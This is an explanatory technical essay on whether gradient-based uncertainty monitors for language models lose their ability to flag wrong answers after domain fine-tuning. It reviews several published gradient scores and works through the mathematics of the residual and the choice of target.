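# Do gradient-based reliability signals vanish after a model is fine-tuned on a domain?

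## What gradient-based monitors measure, and the argument that fine-tuning blinds them

A gradient-based monitor estimates whether a model's answer is reliable by computing how the model's parameters would have to change to fit some answer. It computes this change when the model is used but never applies it. Early monitors worked on image classifiers. Researchers have since adapted them to large language models, which often produce false answers as fluently as true ones.

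Most organizations with a specialized use for a language model fine-tune it on material from their domain, such as medical notes or legal questions, and they want a monitor that works on that material. But training shrinks certain gradients, so a monitor that relies on large gradients as a warning sign may have little signal left in the domain where its users need it.

### Loss, gradient and update

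A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next and turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the true token, the one that actually came next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual form, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each true token, summed over the text. A true token with probability 0.7 adds about 0.36 to the loss, and one with probability 0.98 adds about 0.02.

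The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter. Each number says how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training therefore moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the current parameters, ∇L(θ) for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient as a vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At a fixed learning rate, a larger norm means a larger step.

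The length of a gradient depends partly on the residual, which is the gradient at the model's output scores. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) gives the residual for ordinary classifiers as the predicted probability of each option minus its target value. Suppose a model gives three options the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the target. The residual is then −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If training raises the first probability to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, the residual shrinks to −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. It reaches zero only when the model puts all its probability on the target.

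The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is the residual multiplied by a table of sensitivities, which records how much each output score would change if each parameter changed. This is written ∇L = Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the table of sensitivities and the residual p − y is the predicted probabilities minus the target. The gradient is zero whenever the residual is zero, but when the residual is small and nonzero, the gradient's length also depends on J.

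All of this requires a target. During training, the target comes from the data. When the model is in use, the right answer is unknown, so the monitor's designer has to choose a target, such as the model's own answer, a uniform distribution over all options, or a fixed reply.

After the first general round of training, a model can be trained further in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token loss to example answers, which raises their probability. Continued pretraining applies it to unlabeled text from a domain; *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to specialize a language model in statistics, describes this as a way for a model to learn a field's vocabulary and style. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences among answers, then trains the language model to make answers with high reward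 scores more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program may compare a result with a known solution or, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes, run unit tests on code that the model wrote.

### Re-learning stress

The idea of using gradients to flag unreliable predictions goes back to Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*. They took a trained image classifier and computed the gradient that training would produce if the predicted class were the correct label. A large gradient would mean that the network needed major re-learning to fit its own prediction. They called this "re-learning-stress" and interpreted it as uncertainty.

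Oberdiek and colleagues used small networks with three convolutional layers and an output layer for the ten digits. They trained the networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on another 200,000. For each test image, they computed the gradient of the loss with the predicted class as the target, then summarized it in a few numbers, such as its length, its smallest and largest entries, and its spread. They used these numbers to tell the network's correct predictions from its mistakes, and to tell digits from kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as handwritten letters, shrunken gray photographs and random noise.

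Judging such a monitor requires separating its score from the threshold applied to it. The monitor gives each answer a numerical score, and answers that score above the threshold are flagged. AUROC, the most common measure of a monitor's quality, depends only on the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

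If two wrong answers score 8 and 4 and two right answers score 5 and 1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 6 flags one of the two errors and raises no false alarms. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but the threshold of 6 then flags nothing. Thresholds normally come from a validation set of held-out labeled examples. One standard method picks the threshold that maximizes the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged, then applies it unchanged to new data. This works as long as the new scores have roughly the same range as the old ones.

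Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual rate of being right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This is different from ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) gives the example of a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy, which is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to rank answers because it is the same for all of them.

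Oberdiek and colleagues compared the gradient norm with two simpler scores that need no gradient: the highest probability among the ten classes, and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. The AUROCs below are averages over ten networks.

| What the score has to separate from correctly classified digits | Gradient norm | Highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
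| Misclassified digits | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.884 |
| Gray photographs | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Uniform noise | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.935 |

The gradient norm worked, and detected errors very well, but it did no better than a simpler score, the highest output probability. The two tied on misclassified digits because, when the target is the model's own answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so the gradient is derived from the same number.

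Any gain came from combining many gradient measures with entropy in a second, small classifier. When this classifier was a neural network trained only on digits, it had an AUROC of 0.81 on a mixture of unfamiliar images, against 0.958 for the highest probability. Adding just 200 images of random noise to its training set raised its AUROC to 0.95, and adding 200 photographs and 200 characters from other alphabets as well raised it to 0.966. The improvement over the highest probability was modest and required training on examples of unfamiliar images.

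### Distance in the space of models

*Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) interprets the idea geometrically. Each possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space. A training step moves the network through this space, and the length of the gradient determines how far. A long gradient for some input therefore suggests that the network is far from one that would represent the input properly.

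They also used a different target, a single "confounding label" unlike any label used in training, because computing a gradient for every possible class takes more computation as the number of classes grows. In their main experiments, this label marked every class as correct at once. They reasoned that the network already has the right features for a familiar kind of image and would only need to associate them with the confounding label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also have to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

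In a first trial with a network trained on handwritten digits, gradients were smaller for new digits than for four sets of other images, while the loss values overlapped. For the main experiments, Lee and AlRegib measured the gradient separately in each part of the network and trained a small detector on those measurements. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the detector picked out images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.883 for the highest-probability score. On photographs from another collection, its AUROC was 0.932, while a rival method using the network's internal activations reached 0.997. On traffic signs with the mildest level of added noise, the detector scored 0.502, about the same as chance.

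These results are limited evidence about monitoring answers, for two reasons. The detector was trained on gradients from both the familiar and the unfamiliar set, so its high scores show that the two kinds of gradient differ, but not how well a threshold on gradient length alone would have worked. Lee and AlRegib also tested whether the detector could recognize unfamiliar inputs but, unlike Oberdiek and colleagues, did not test whether gradients could be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones among familiar inputs.

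That second limit matters because Lee and AlRegib explicitly assume that a fully trained network has settled on a solution, so it should need no drastic update for inputs that resemble its training data. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) repeats the point. This helps with detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the detector relies on familiar ones producing small gradients, but it could make errors on familiar material harder to catch. Fine-tuning makes a domain familiar, so if familiar inputs produce small gradients, right and wrong answers in that domain may both produce them.

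Monitors for language models now use similar ideas. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and could be reduced with more data. They measure it as the variance in a predicted probability when the parameters take other plausible values. For small changes, this variance is approximately gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the probability and Σ describes how uncertain the parameters are and how they vary together. Usually only the developer has the data needed to estimate Σ, so they treat every parameter as equally uncertain and independent of the rest. The estimate then reduces to the squared gradient norm, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

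On TruthfulQA, a question set where several answers can look plausible, this estimate combined with a measure of ambiguity in the output reached a mean AUROC of 0.63, the best of the methods compared. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, it fell to near chance. These were pretrained models with no domain fine-tuning, so the signal in this form was weak even without it.

### The argument in five premises

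Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on thousands of answered questions about drug doses. A nurse asks a new one and the model gives a wrong dose. Because the training made answers of this type highly probable, the wrong dose too produces a small residual and a short gradient. The monitor's score stays low and nobody checks the answer. Put more carefully, the argument runs:

1. Training lowers the loss gradients on its data.
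2. This holds for each example, not only on average.
3. It extends to new in-domain inputs, that is, inputs of the same kind as the fine-tuning data that were not themselves in the training set.
4. The monitor reads the size of that same gradient.
5. A smaller signal separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

If all five hold, a monitor gets worse at finding errors in the domain its model was fine-tuned on. If one fails for a particular monitor or kind of training, the argument does not apply to that case, although the monitor might still get worse for another reason.

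The evidence for the first premise comes from the residual formula, which shows what happens as a model fits its targets, and from measurements of gradients before and after fine-tuning.

The second calls for gradients recorded one example at a time, because large gradients that point in opposing directions can cancel when averaged. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) tracks each training example's gradient norm from early to late in fine-tuning and uses the size of the drop to decide which examples to keep.

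The third requires comparing training members (examples in the training set) with fresh examples from the same source. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) uses the gradients of individual examples to study how a gap between the two develops during fine-tuning. Its measure is designed to ignore the total size of each gradient and keep only how the gradient is distributed over the parameters, so it is more relevant to the mechanism behind such a gap than to whether gradients shrink.

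The fourth premise can be checked without an experiment, because the monitor's definition specifies which target it uses and whether it measures the gradient's length or something else. For example, Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use a uniform target and expect longer gradients on familiar inputs. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use fixed replies and compare a gradient's direction with the directions of average gradients from labeled examples.

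The fifth claim is about ranking. The most direct evidence is the same monitor's AUROC on new in-domain questions before and after fine-tuning, computed with labels that mark which answers were wrong. Counting missed errors at the old threshold would not settle the claim, because that count can rise when only the scale of the scores has changed.

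## The answer depends on which target the gradient is taken against

The fourth premise is that a monitor measures the same gradient that training makes small. This is false by construction for several well-known monitors. Training shrinks the gradient of the loss against the answers in the training data, but a monitor computes a gradient against a target its designer chose. That gradient may shrink, grow or hardly change as the model becomes more confident.

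### Features times residual

The last layer of a classifier or language model receives a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers have computed from the input. It multiplies them by a table of weights to get one output score per option. For the weight W_ij, which connects feature h_i to option j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∂L/∂W_ij = h_i (p_j − y_j)

where p_j − y_j is option j's entry in the residual. The absolute values of all the gradient's entries add up to its L1 norm, an alternative measure of length that involves no squaring. Huang and colleagues showed, for a uniform target, that it splits into two factors, and the same holds for any other target:

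‖∂L/∂W‖₁ = (Σ|h_i|) × (Σ|p_j − y_j|)

The first factor is the feature size, and the second is the residual size. With features of 2 and −1 and a residual of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the feature size is 3 and the residual size is 0.8. Their product, the L1 norm, is 2.4. The target affects only the residual size, so comparing targets at the last layer means comparing residual sizes.

If the target is the model's own top answer, with probability p, the residual is p − 1 for that option and the predicted probability for each of the others. Those other probabilities sum to 1 − p, so the residual size (the sum of absolute values) is 2(1 − p). If the target is uniform over C options, the residual size is Σ|p_k − 1/C|, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are all equal and grows as probability concentrates on one option.

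*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proposed ExGrad, a score that uses each option as the target in turn. (OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data.) ExGrad averages the gradient sizes, each weighted by the probability the model gives that option. Each option contributes p_k × 2(1 − p_k), so the total is 2Σp_k(1 − p_k).

Other monitors differentiate the probability of the top answer directly instead of the loss. The gradient of a probability is p times the gradient of its logarithm, so the residual size changes from 2(1 − p) to 2p(1 − p). A monitor may also use a fixed reply such as "Sure" as its target, whatever the model would have answered. If the model gives that reply probability r, the residual size is 2(1 − r).

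Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 afterwards, and the third option is the fixed reply.

| Target | Residual size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own top answer | 2(1 − p) | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Every option in turn, weighted by probability (ExGrad) | 2Σp_k(1 − p_k) | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| None: gradient of the top answer's probability | 2p(1 − p) | 0.48 | 0.04 |
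| Uniform distribution | Σ\|p_k − 1/C\| | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Fixed reply that is rare in the training data | 2(1 − r) | 1.80 | 1.99 |

The first three scores fall by more than 90%. The uniform-target score more than doubles, and the fixed-reply score rises slightly toward its maximum of 2. A monitor that treats a small gradient as a sign of safety would stop raising alerts if it used any of the first three scores, but not if it used the uniform-target score.

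When the model answers wrongly, training against the correct answer would produce a different gradient from any of these. If the third option is correct, the loss against it has a residual size of 1.99 after fine-tuning, close to the largest possible value, because the model is confidently wrong. Computing this large gradient requires the answer key. A monitor without the key that uses the model's own answer as its target gets a residual size of 0.04.

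### When a fixed reply escapes, and when a longer gradient is no better

The gradient against a fixed reply stays large unless fine-tuning makes that reply likely. Training on drug-dose answers that begin with a number, for example, leaves "Sure" improbable as a first word. But many instruction-tuning sets contain answers that open with a stock phrase. If most of the training answers begin with "Sure", the model may come to give it a probability of 0.98 on every question in the domain, and the residual size then drops to 0.04 for right and wrong answers alike. Users of such a monitor can check for this by counting how many fine-tuning answers open with the chosen reply.

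A score that doesn't shrink isn't necessarily useful, though. If "Sure" has a probability near zero on every question, the residual size is close to 2 on every question, and the score can distinguish inputs only through the features.

The uniform target has a similar weakness. In the three-option example, the own-answer and uniform-target residual sizes add up to 1.33 both before and after fine-tuning. Their sum is constant whenever only one option has a probability above 1/C, so the two sizes rank answers in exactly opposite orders. A longer gradient therefore contains no extra information about confidence.

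The uniform-target score can even be harder to use than the own-answer score. For example, a fine-tuned model might give two answers with top probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95. Their own-answer sizes are 0.04 and 0.10, a ratio of 2.5, while their uniform-target sizes are 1.29 and 1.23, which differ by 5%. The full score also includes the feature size. If that varies by 10% between questions, it can reverse the order of the uniform-target scores but not of the own-answer scores.

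The effect is stronger with a language model's full vocabulary. If three of 100,000 possible tokens share all the probability, the L1 norm of the uniform-target residual is about 1.9999 whether their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Real predictions leave some probability in a long tail of other tokens, so the L1 norm retains a little more information than in this example. The ordinary gradient norm, which squares the entries, retains much more. Its residual factor rises from 0.68 to 0.98 between the same two distributions. The choice of norm can therefore matter as much as the choice of target.

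### GradNorm

The best-known monitor with a uniform target is GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues built in 2021 to recognize images unlike a classifier's training data. It measures the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient. They tested it on a network that Google had trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs. They took unfamiliar images from four other collections (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), using only categories that ImageNet lacks. They set the threshold so that 95% of ImageNet images passed as familiar, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed.

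GradNorm did clearly better than the other methods, but it still missed 54.7% of the unfamiliar images on average. The next best method, the energy score, missed 71.0%, and the highest-probability score missed 77.0%. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the output scores and needs no gradient.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the uniform target with the class the network predicted. This reversed the trend, so familiar images had shorter gradients than unfamiliar ones, as expected when training minimizes that loss. The two groups also overlapped heavily. On SUN, the false-positive rate was about 48 percentage points higher than with the uniform target.

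They credit this gap to the uniform target's use of all the classes. The split into features and residual suggests another reason. In their measurements, familiar images had larger features. With a uniform target, familiar images also have a larger residual, so the two factors reinforce each other. With the predicted class as the target, familiar images have a smaller residual, so the factors work against each other. Feature size alone had an AUROC of 0.75 and residual size alone 0.82, while their product had 0.86.

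GradNorm avoids the fourth premise, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong, which is what a hospital needs to know about its drug-dose model. Fine-tuning on a domain should raise GradNorm's scores there, but this only correctly marks the domain as familiar. GradNorm's advantage may also depend on the model. In a family of five networks, its AUROC fell from 0.85 for one of the smaller networks to 0.79 for the widest network of the same depth. Huang and colleagues suspect that surplus parameters make the gradients for familiar and unfamiliar inputs more alike.

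*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) estimates a classifier's overall accuracy on unlabeled, shifted data, a task closer to error detection. It uses the size of the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, taken against labels generated by a rule instead of a uniform target. The result is one number for a whole dataset, so it can show that a model is failing often but not which answers are wrong.

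### Whether the gradient adds anything

If a last-layer gradient is only features times residual, the forward pass provides both factors and there is no need to take a gradient. Igoe and colleagues raised this objection and tested it. They compared seven gradient scores, including GradNorm and ExGrad, with the residual factors of GradNorm and ExGrad alone, which use only the output probabilities. Each network classified handwritten digits, house numbers or small photographs, and had to recognize images from the other two sets as unfamiliar.

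The two output-only scores had the highest mean AUROCs, at 0.935 and 0.933, followed by ExGrad at about 0.925 and GradNorm at 0.906. On these small image sets, multiplying by the feature size made the scores slightly worse.

The result was different on ImageNet, where GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.864 and energy, the best output-only score, had 0.827, so the features did help. But multiplying the energy score by the feature size gave 0.879, again with no gradient. This leaves a narrower objection than "output probabilities are enough", which is that everything in GradNorm can be obtained with less computation and combined more effectively.

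ExGrad did poorly on ImageNet, scoring 0.694. This may be partly because its residual shrinks on familiar images while the features grow, the same conflict seen earlier with the predicted class as the target. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version with the residual's direction reversed scored only 0.748. Igoe and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

A poor choice of target can make the gradient zero for every input, as happens in one of Igoe and colleagues' seven scores. That score averages the gradients over the model's own probabilities, then takes the length of the average. This makes the model's own prediction the target, so in exact arithmetic the residual is zero, and so is the average gradient, for any model and any input. They still report AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.741 for this score, and those rankings presumably came from rounding errors.

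They also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation that gradients detect unfamiliar inputs because the network would have to learn new features to represent them. A network can fit one image to an arbitrary target by adjusting its answer for that image, without learning new features. So they designed a loss that also included one labeled training image from each class, which the network could fit only by keeping its ability to classify. If the signal came from the need for new features, gradients from all layers should have beaten gradients from the last layer alone. Instead, all layers scored 0.787 and the last layer scored 0.925.

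A fine-tuned model's last-layer gradient score therefore depends on how fine-tuning changes the model's confidence. If the model becomes more confident in its right answers and less confident in its wrong ones, the score improves. If it becomes equally confident in both, the score gets worse, and choosing a different target from the table can't fix this because every target's residual comes from the same probabilities. The score's only other factor is the feature size, which fine-tuning may also change.

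Gradients from earlier layers might escape this limit, since they also depend on how sensitive the output is to each layer's parameters. Kamat and colleagues measured gradients layer by layer in eleven language models. They beat confidence-based baselines by 3 to 8 percentage points at detecting false answers, and found over 97% of the useful signal in the final five layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to examine a model's internals. It groups methods by the stage of computation they read and ranks those stages by how much information they retain, with internal states ahead of output probabilities. In one example, a small model's sampled answers to a math question are all wrong in the same way, while its internal state still lies near a direction associated with uncertainty.

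### Reading the sign the wrong way

Wang and Ji (2024) give the theoretical case for short gradients on familiar inputs in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. They argue that with unlimited training data around an input, a sufficiently flexible network and a globally optimal fit, the gradient of the network's output is zero at and near that input. This is a strong requirement, because the gradient of a probability at the last layer follows the formula 2p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. If a blurred digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the best possible model assigns 0.5 to each and still has a sizable gradient, however much data it has seen.

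Their own score, REGrad, takes each class as the target in turn, as ExGrad does, but weights classes by the square root of their probability so that the top class dominates less. The full version gives more weight to deeper layers and averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the image. On average, it detected unfamiliar images better than the other methods.

In the same comparison, GradNorm's AUROCs were far below chance, such as 0.107 for telling small photographs from house numbers. This is probably because Wang and Ji treated every score as an uncertainty, with larger values meaning less familiar images, while GradNorm is larger for familiar ones. Reversing the score raises that AUROC to 0.893, slightly above ExGrad's 0.889. A team that changes targets but keeps its old alarm rule could make the same mistake, and its monitor would then flag the most familiar inputs first.

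Wang and Ji also tested whether the scores rank a classifier's correct predictions above its mistakes on familiar images, which many papers on gradient monitors don't test. REGrad scored 0.904, barely above entropy's 0.902, and ExGrad scored 0.897 (higher is better). Wang and Ji suggest that the output probabilities are already a good guide to whether a prediction is right.

### The squared gradient of a probability

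Grünefeld and colleagues avoid choosing a target, because they differentiate the probability of the model's answer instead of a loss. Their estimate of its variance comes from treating the probability as a straight-line function of the parameters near their trained values θ*:

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

Only θ varies on the right-hand side, so the variance is gᵀΣg, where Σ is the spread of plausible parameters. If we assume this spread is the same in every direction, the variance is the squared gradient norm ‖g‖² times a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. For an answer of several tokens, the method averages the token probabilities before taking the gradient, so the norm is larger when the gradients of different tokens point the same way than when they cancel.

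Treating all directions alike is a strong assumption. Grünefeld and colleagues defend it partly by showing that the usual alternative, weighting directions by curvature estimated from stand-in data, lowers the uncertainty on whatever topics that data covers. They also see it as an advantage that training suppresses gradients in well-learned regions, because a measure of missing knowledge should be small there. Those who argue that fine-tuning stops monitors from detecting errors see the same suppression as a defect. Both views can be right, because a model can know a domain well overall and still get particular questions wrong.

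The score's residual size, 2p(1 − p), is small when p is near 0 or 1. An answer with a probability of 0.02 gets the same residual size as one with 0.98, so a very unlikely answer looks as safe as a near-certain one. Grünefeld and colleagues pair this score with a second one, p(1 − p), for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from a question having several acceptable answers and would not be removed by more data. The second score is half the residual size of the first, so anything the gradient adds to the second score must come from the features and the earlier layers.

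To check the approximation, they used problems small enough to compute the real variance. They drew many plausible parameter settings with a sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared the variance across those samples with ‖g‖². On six classification problems with two-dimensional inputs, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, where 1 means identical order. They then enlarged the network on one problem from 12 parameters to about a million. The correlation fell from 0.97 to as low as 0.66 at middle sizes, then rose to 0.87. With a reference method that needs less compute, they could test networks of up to 67 million parameters, and the correlation stayed at 0.96 or above. The language models in their main experiment have a billion parameters or more, so the approximation's accuracy on those models is extrapolated from smaller networks.

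Those tests show that the squared norm can approximate the variance it stands for, but the evidence that this variance points to wrong answers was weak on the four language models tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4). Another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference. The table gives mean AUROCs and includes two rival methods: asking the model whether its own answer is true, and semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary.

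| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm alone | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output ambiguity, p(1 − p), alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The gradient score by itself was near chance on TriviaQA, although the paper's abstract attributes that result to the combined score. Adding the gradient to p(1 − p) raised AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA, which was statistically significant, and by 0.006 on TriviaQA, which was not. Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of question. TriviaQA questions are about single facts, and a model can be as confident in a distorted memory as in an accurate one. TruthfulQA questions are about popular misconceptions, where a common false answer competes with true ones. The gradient score's main advantage was that it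 ran 46 to 107 times faster than the methods that sample extra answers.

The averages hide large differences between models. Phi-4's gradient score had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA but 0.42 on TriviaQA, so the relationship between gradient size and correctness also changed with the questions. To see whether this relationship carries over between models, Grünefeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the gradient scores of three models and tested it on the fourth. The mean AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. For Phi-4 it was 0.37 and 0.40, so the rule learned from the other models tended to rank its correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. Dividing the gradient scores by the size of the model's parameters did not help.

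They conclude that the score needs separate calibration for each model. A rule fitted before fine-tuning might still transfer, because a fine-tuned model is much closer to its parent than Phi-4 is to Llama. But the experiment did not include a fine-tuned model and its parent, so it would be unwise to assume this without checking.

### Gradients in semantic space

All of these methods have trouble with questions that have several good answers. Suppose a question has two, and a perfectly trained model gives each a probability of 0.5. Whichever one it produces, the residual size against its own answer is 1.0, more than the 0.80 that the example had before fine-tuning, even though the model has nothing left to learn. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this problem with SemGrad, a method based on the idea that a model that knows the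 answer should give much the same response when someone rewords the question.

When the model is in use, SemGrad differentiates the log-probability of the model's answer with respect to the model's hidden states, the internal vectors that each layer computes for each token, instead of its parameters. It does not reword any text. If a small shift in the vectors that encode the question's meaning would greatly change the answer's probability, the gradient is large and SemGrad treats the answer as uncertain. SemGrad weights each token in proportion to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point, so predictable filler words contribute little. The final score is the mean absolute value of the gradient's entries.

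This only makes sense for hidden states that encode meaning. To find them, *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* scores each token position and layer by the average similarity of its hidden states across paraphrases of the same question, minus their average similarity across unrelated questions. In each model, one token position near the end of the input scored highest on every dataset, and only the deeper half of the layers scored well there. SemGrad uses that position and those layers, except the last layer. Hidden states with higher scores also gave better error detection, which supports the idea that the states need to encode meaning.

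The tests used three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, SemGrad's AUROC averaged 0.70, against 0.67 for a parameter gradient with the same token weights. On TriviaQA, where most questions have a single answer, the parameter gradient did better, at 0.85 against SemGrad's 0.82. The plain log-probability of the answer reached 0.84 on TriviaQA, so the parameter gradient led it by only about one point, as expected from the split into features and residual. On TruthfulQA, the parameter gradient led the log-probability by about six points.

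These TriviaQA figures are far from the 0.52 that Grünefeld and colleagues report for their gradient score. The two gradient scores are computed differently. One uses the logarithm of the probability and only the output layer, while the other uses the probability itself. But semantic entropy, which involves no gradient, also differed between the experiments, scoring 0.55 in Grünefeld's and about 0.80 in SemGrad's. Much of the gap must therefore come from the choice of models and questions and from how each team decided which answers were correct.

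SemGrad takes the gradient with respect to hidden states instead of parameters, but its target is still the model's own answer. By the chain rule, this gradient still passes through the output scores, so it is the residual multiplied by a matrix of the scores' sensitivities to the hidden states. When fine-tuning pushes the answer's probability toward 1, the semantic gradient therefore tends toward zero along with the parameter gradient, and the entropy weights shrink it further.

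HybridGrad, a combined score, had the best overall average, at 0.77. It weights the parameter gradient by e^(−ω), where ω is the mean entropy per token, and SemGrad by 1 − e^(−ω). The parameter gradient's weight is 0.37 at an entropy of 1 and 0.90 at an entropy of 0.1. If fine-tuning makes a model confident in its domain, HybridGrad would therefore rely more on the parameter gradient in that domain.

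## Which gradients training makes small, and what a monitor loses when they shrink

The choice of target settles which gradient a monitor measures. It does not settle how far fine-tuning shrinks that gradient, or on which inputs. Three claims about this are easy to confuse:

- The average gradient over the training set is close to zero.
- The gradient of every single training example is close to zero.
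- The gradients on new questions from the same domain are close to zero.

A monitor scores one new question at a time, so only the claim about new questions applies to it directly. Neither of the other two claims implies that one.

### How an average hides large gradients

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the same dosing question twice, once with the answer "5 mg" and once with "10 mg". The average loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The residual is then −0.5 and 0.5 for the first copy, and 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. Both copies have the same input and therefore the same table of sensitivities, so their parameter gradients are opposites and average to zero. Each copy still has a residual size of 1.0, half the maximum. Further training cannot shrink both residuals, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of the other.

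The same thing can happen with any set of gradients, because

mean of ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + σ²

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, ḡ is the average gradient, and σ² is the mean squared distance of the individual gradients from that average. If ḡ is zero, σ can still have any value.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured both quantities in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. In their standard run, which trained an image classifier on ImageNet, the average gradient's length was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, while σ grew during training and was mostly between 4 and 12. With an average of 0.5 and a σ of 10, the typical length of an individual gradient (its root mean square) is 10.01. The length of the average gradient is therefore almost no guide to the length of individual ones.

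In that run, even the average gradient stayed about the same after the loss leveled off, and a run of 300 epochs (passes through the training set) did not bring it to zero. Zhang and colleagues found the same with Transformer-XL, a language model they trained on Wikipedia articles. They suggest that the parameters never settle, and give the example of a two-parameter function on which gradient descent settles with a learning rate of 0.01 but jumps between a few points forever with a rate of 0.04. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image set, the average gradient did reach zero.

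Other measurements are just as mixed. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that with good optimizers, the average gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, hardly shrank for GPT-2, and grew on ImageNet.

The gradient norm can also rise for reasons unrelated to how well the model fits. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a small language model on 200 billion tokens and saw its gradient norm more than double toward the end. The cause was an interaction between normalization and weight decay. A normalization step after a layer rescales the layer's output to a standard size, so halving the layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the layer's gradient. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which pushes the gradient up. The two effects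 balance when

‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/γ)

where w stands for the layer's weights, λ for the strength of the decay and γ for the learning rate. Most training schedules lower the learning rate toward zero at the end. Cutting it to a hundredth raises the balance point tenfold, although the actual ratio lags behind. When Defazio corrected the weight decay for this, most of the rise disappeared. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which tests a training method designed to work without such a schedule, also reports a norm that more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier with 0.002.

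This mostly changes the scale of a monitor's signal. Smaller weights in a normalized layer multiply that layer's gradient by the same factor for every input, whether the answer is right or wrong. But if a monitor adds up gradients from several layers, the change can also alter how much each layer contributes to the total.

### When every training example's gradient shrinks

A training loss very close to zero means that nearly all the residuals are small, because losses are never negative and so can't cancel. If N tokens have an average loss of ε, no single token has a loss above Nε. A token with loss ℓ has probability e^(−ℓ), so its residual size is 2(1 − e^(−ℓ)), which is never more than 2ℓ. An average gradient close to zero doesn't guarantee small residuals, because gradients from different tokens can cancel.

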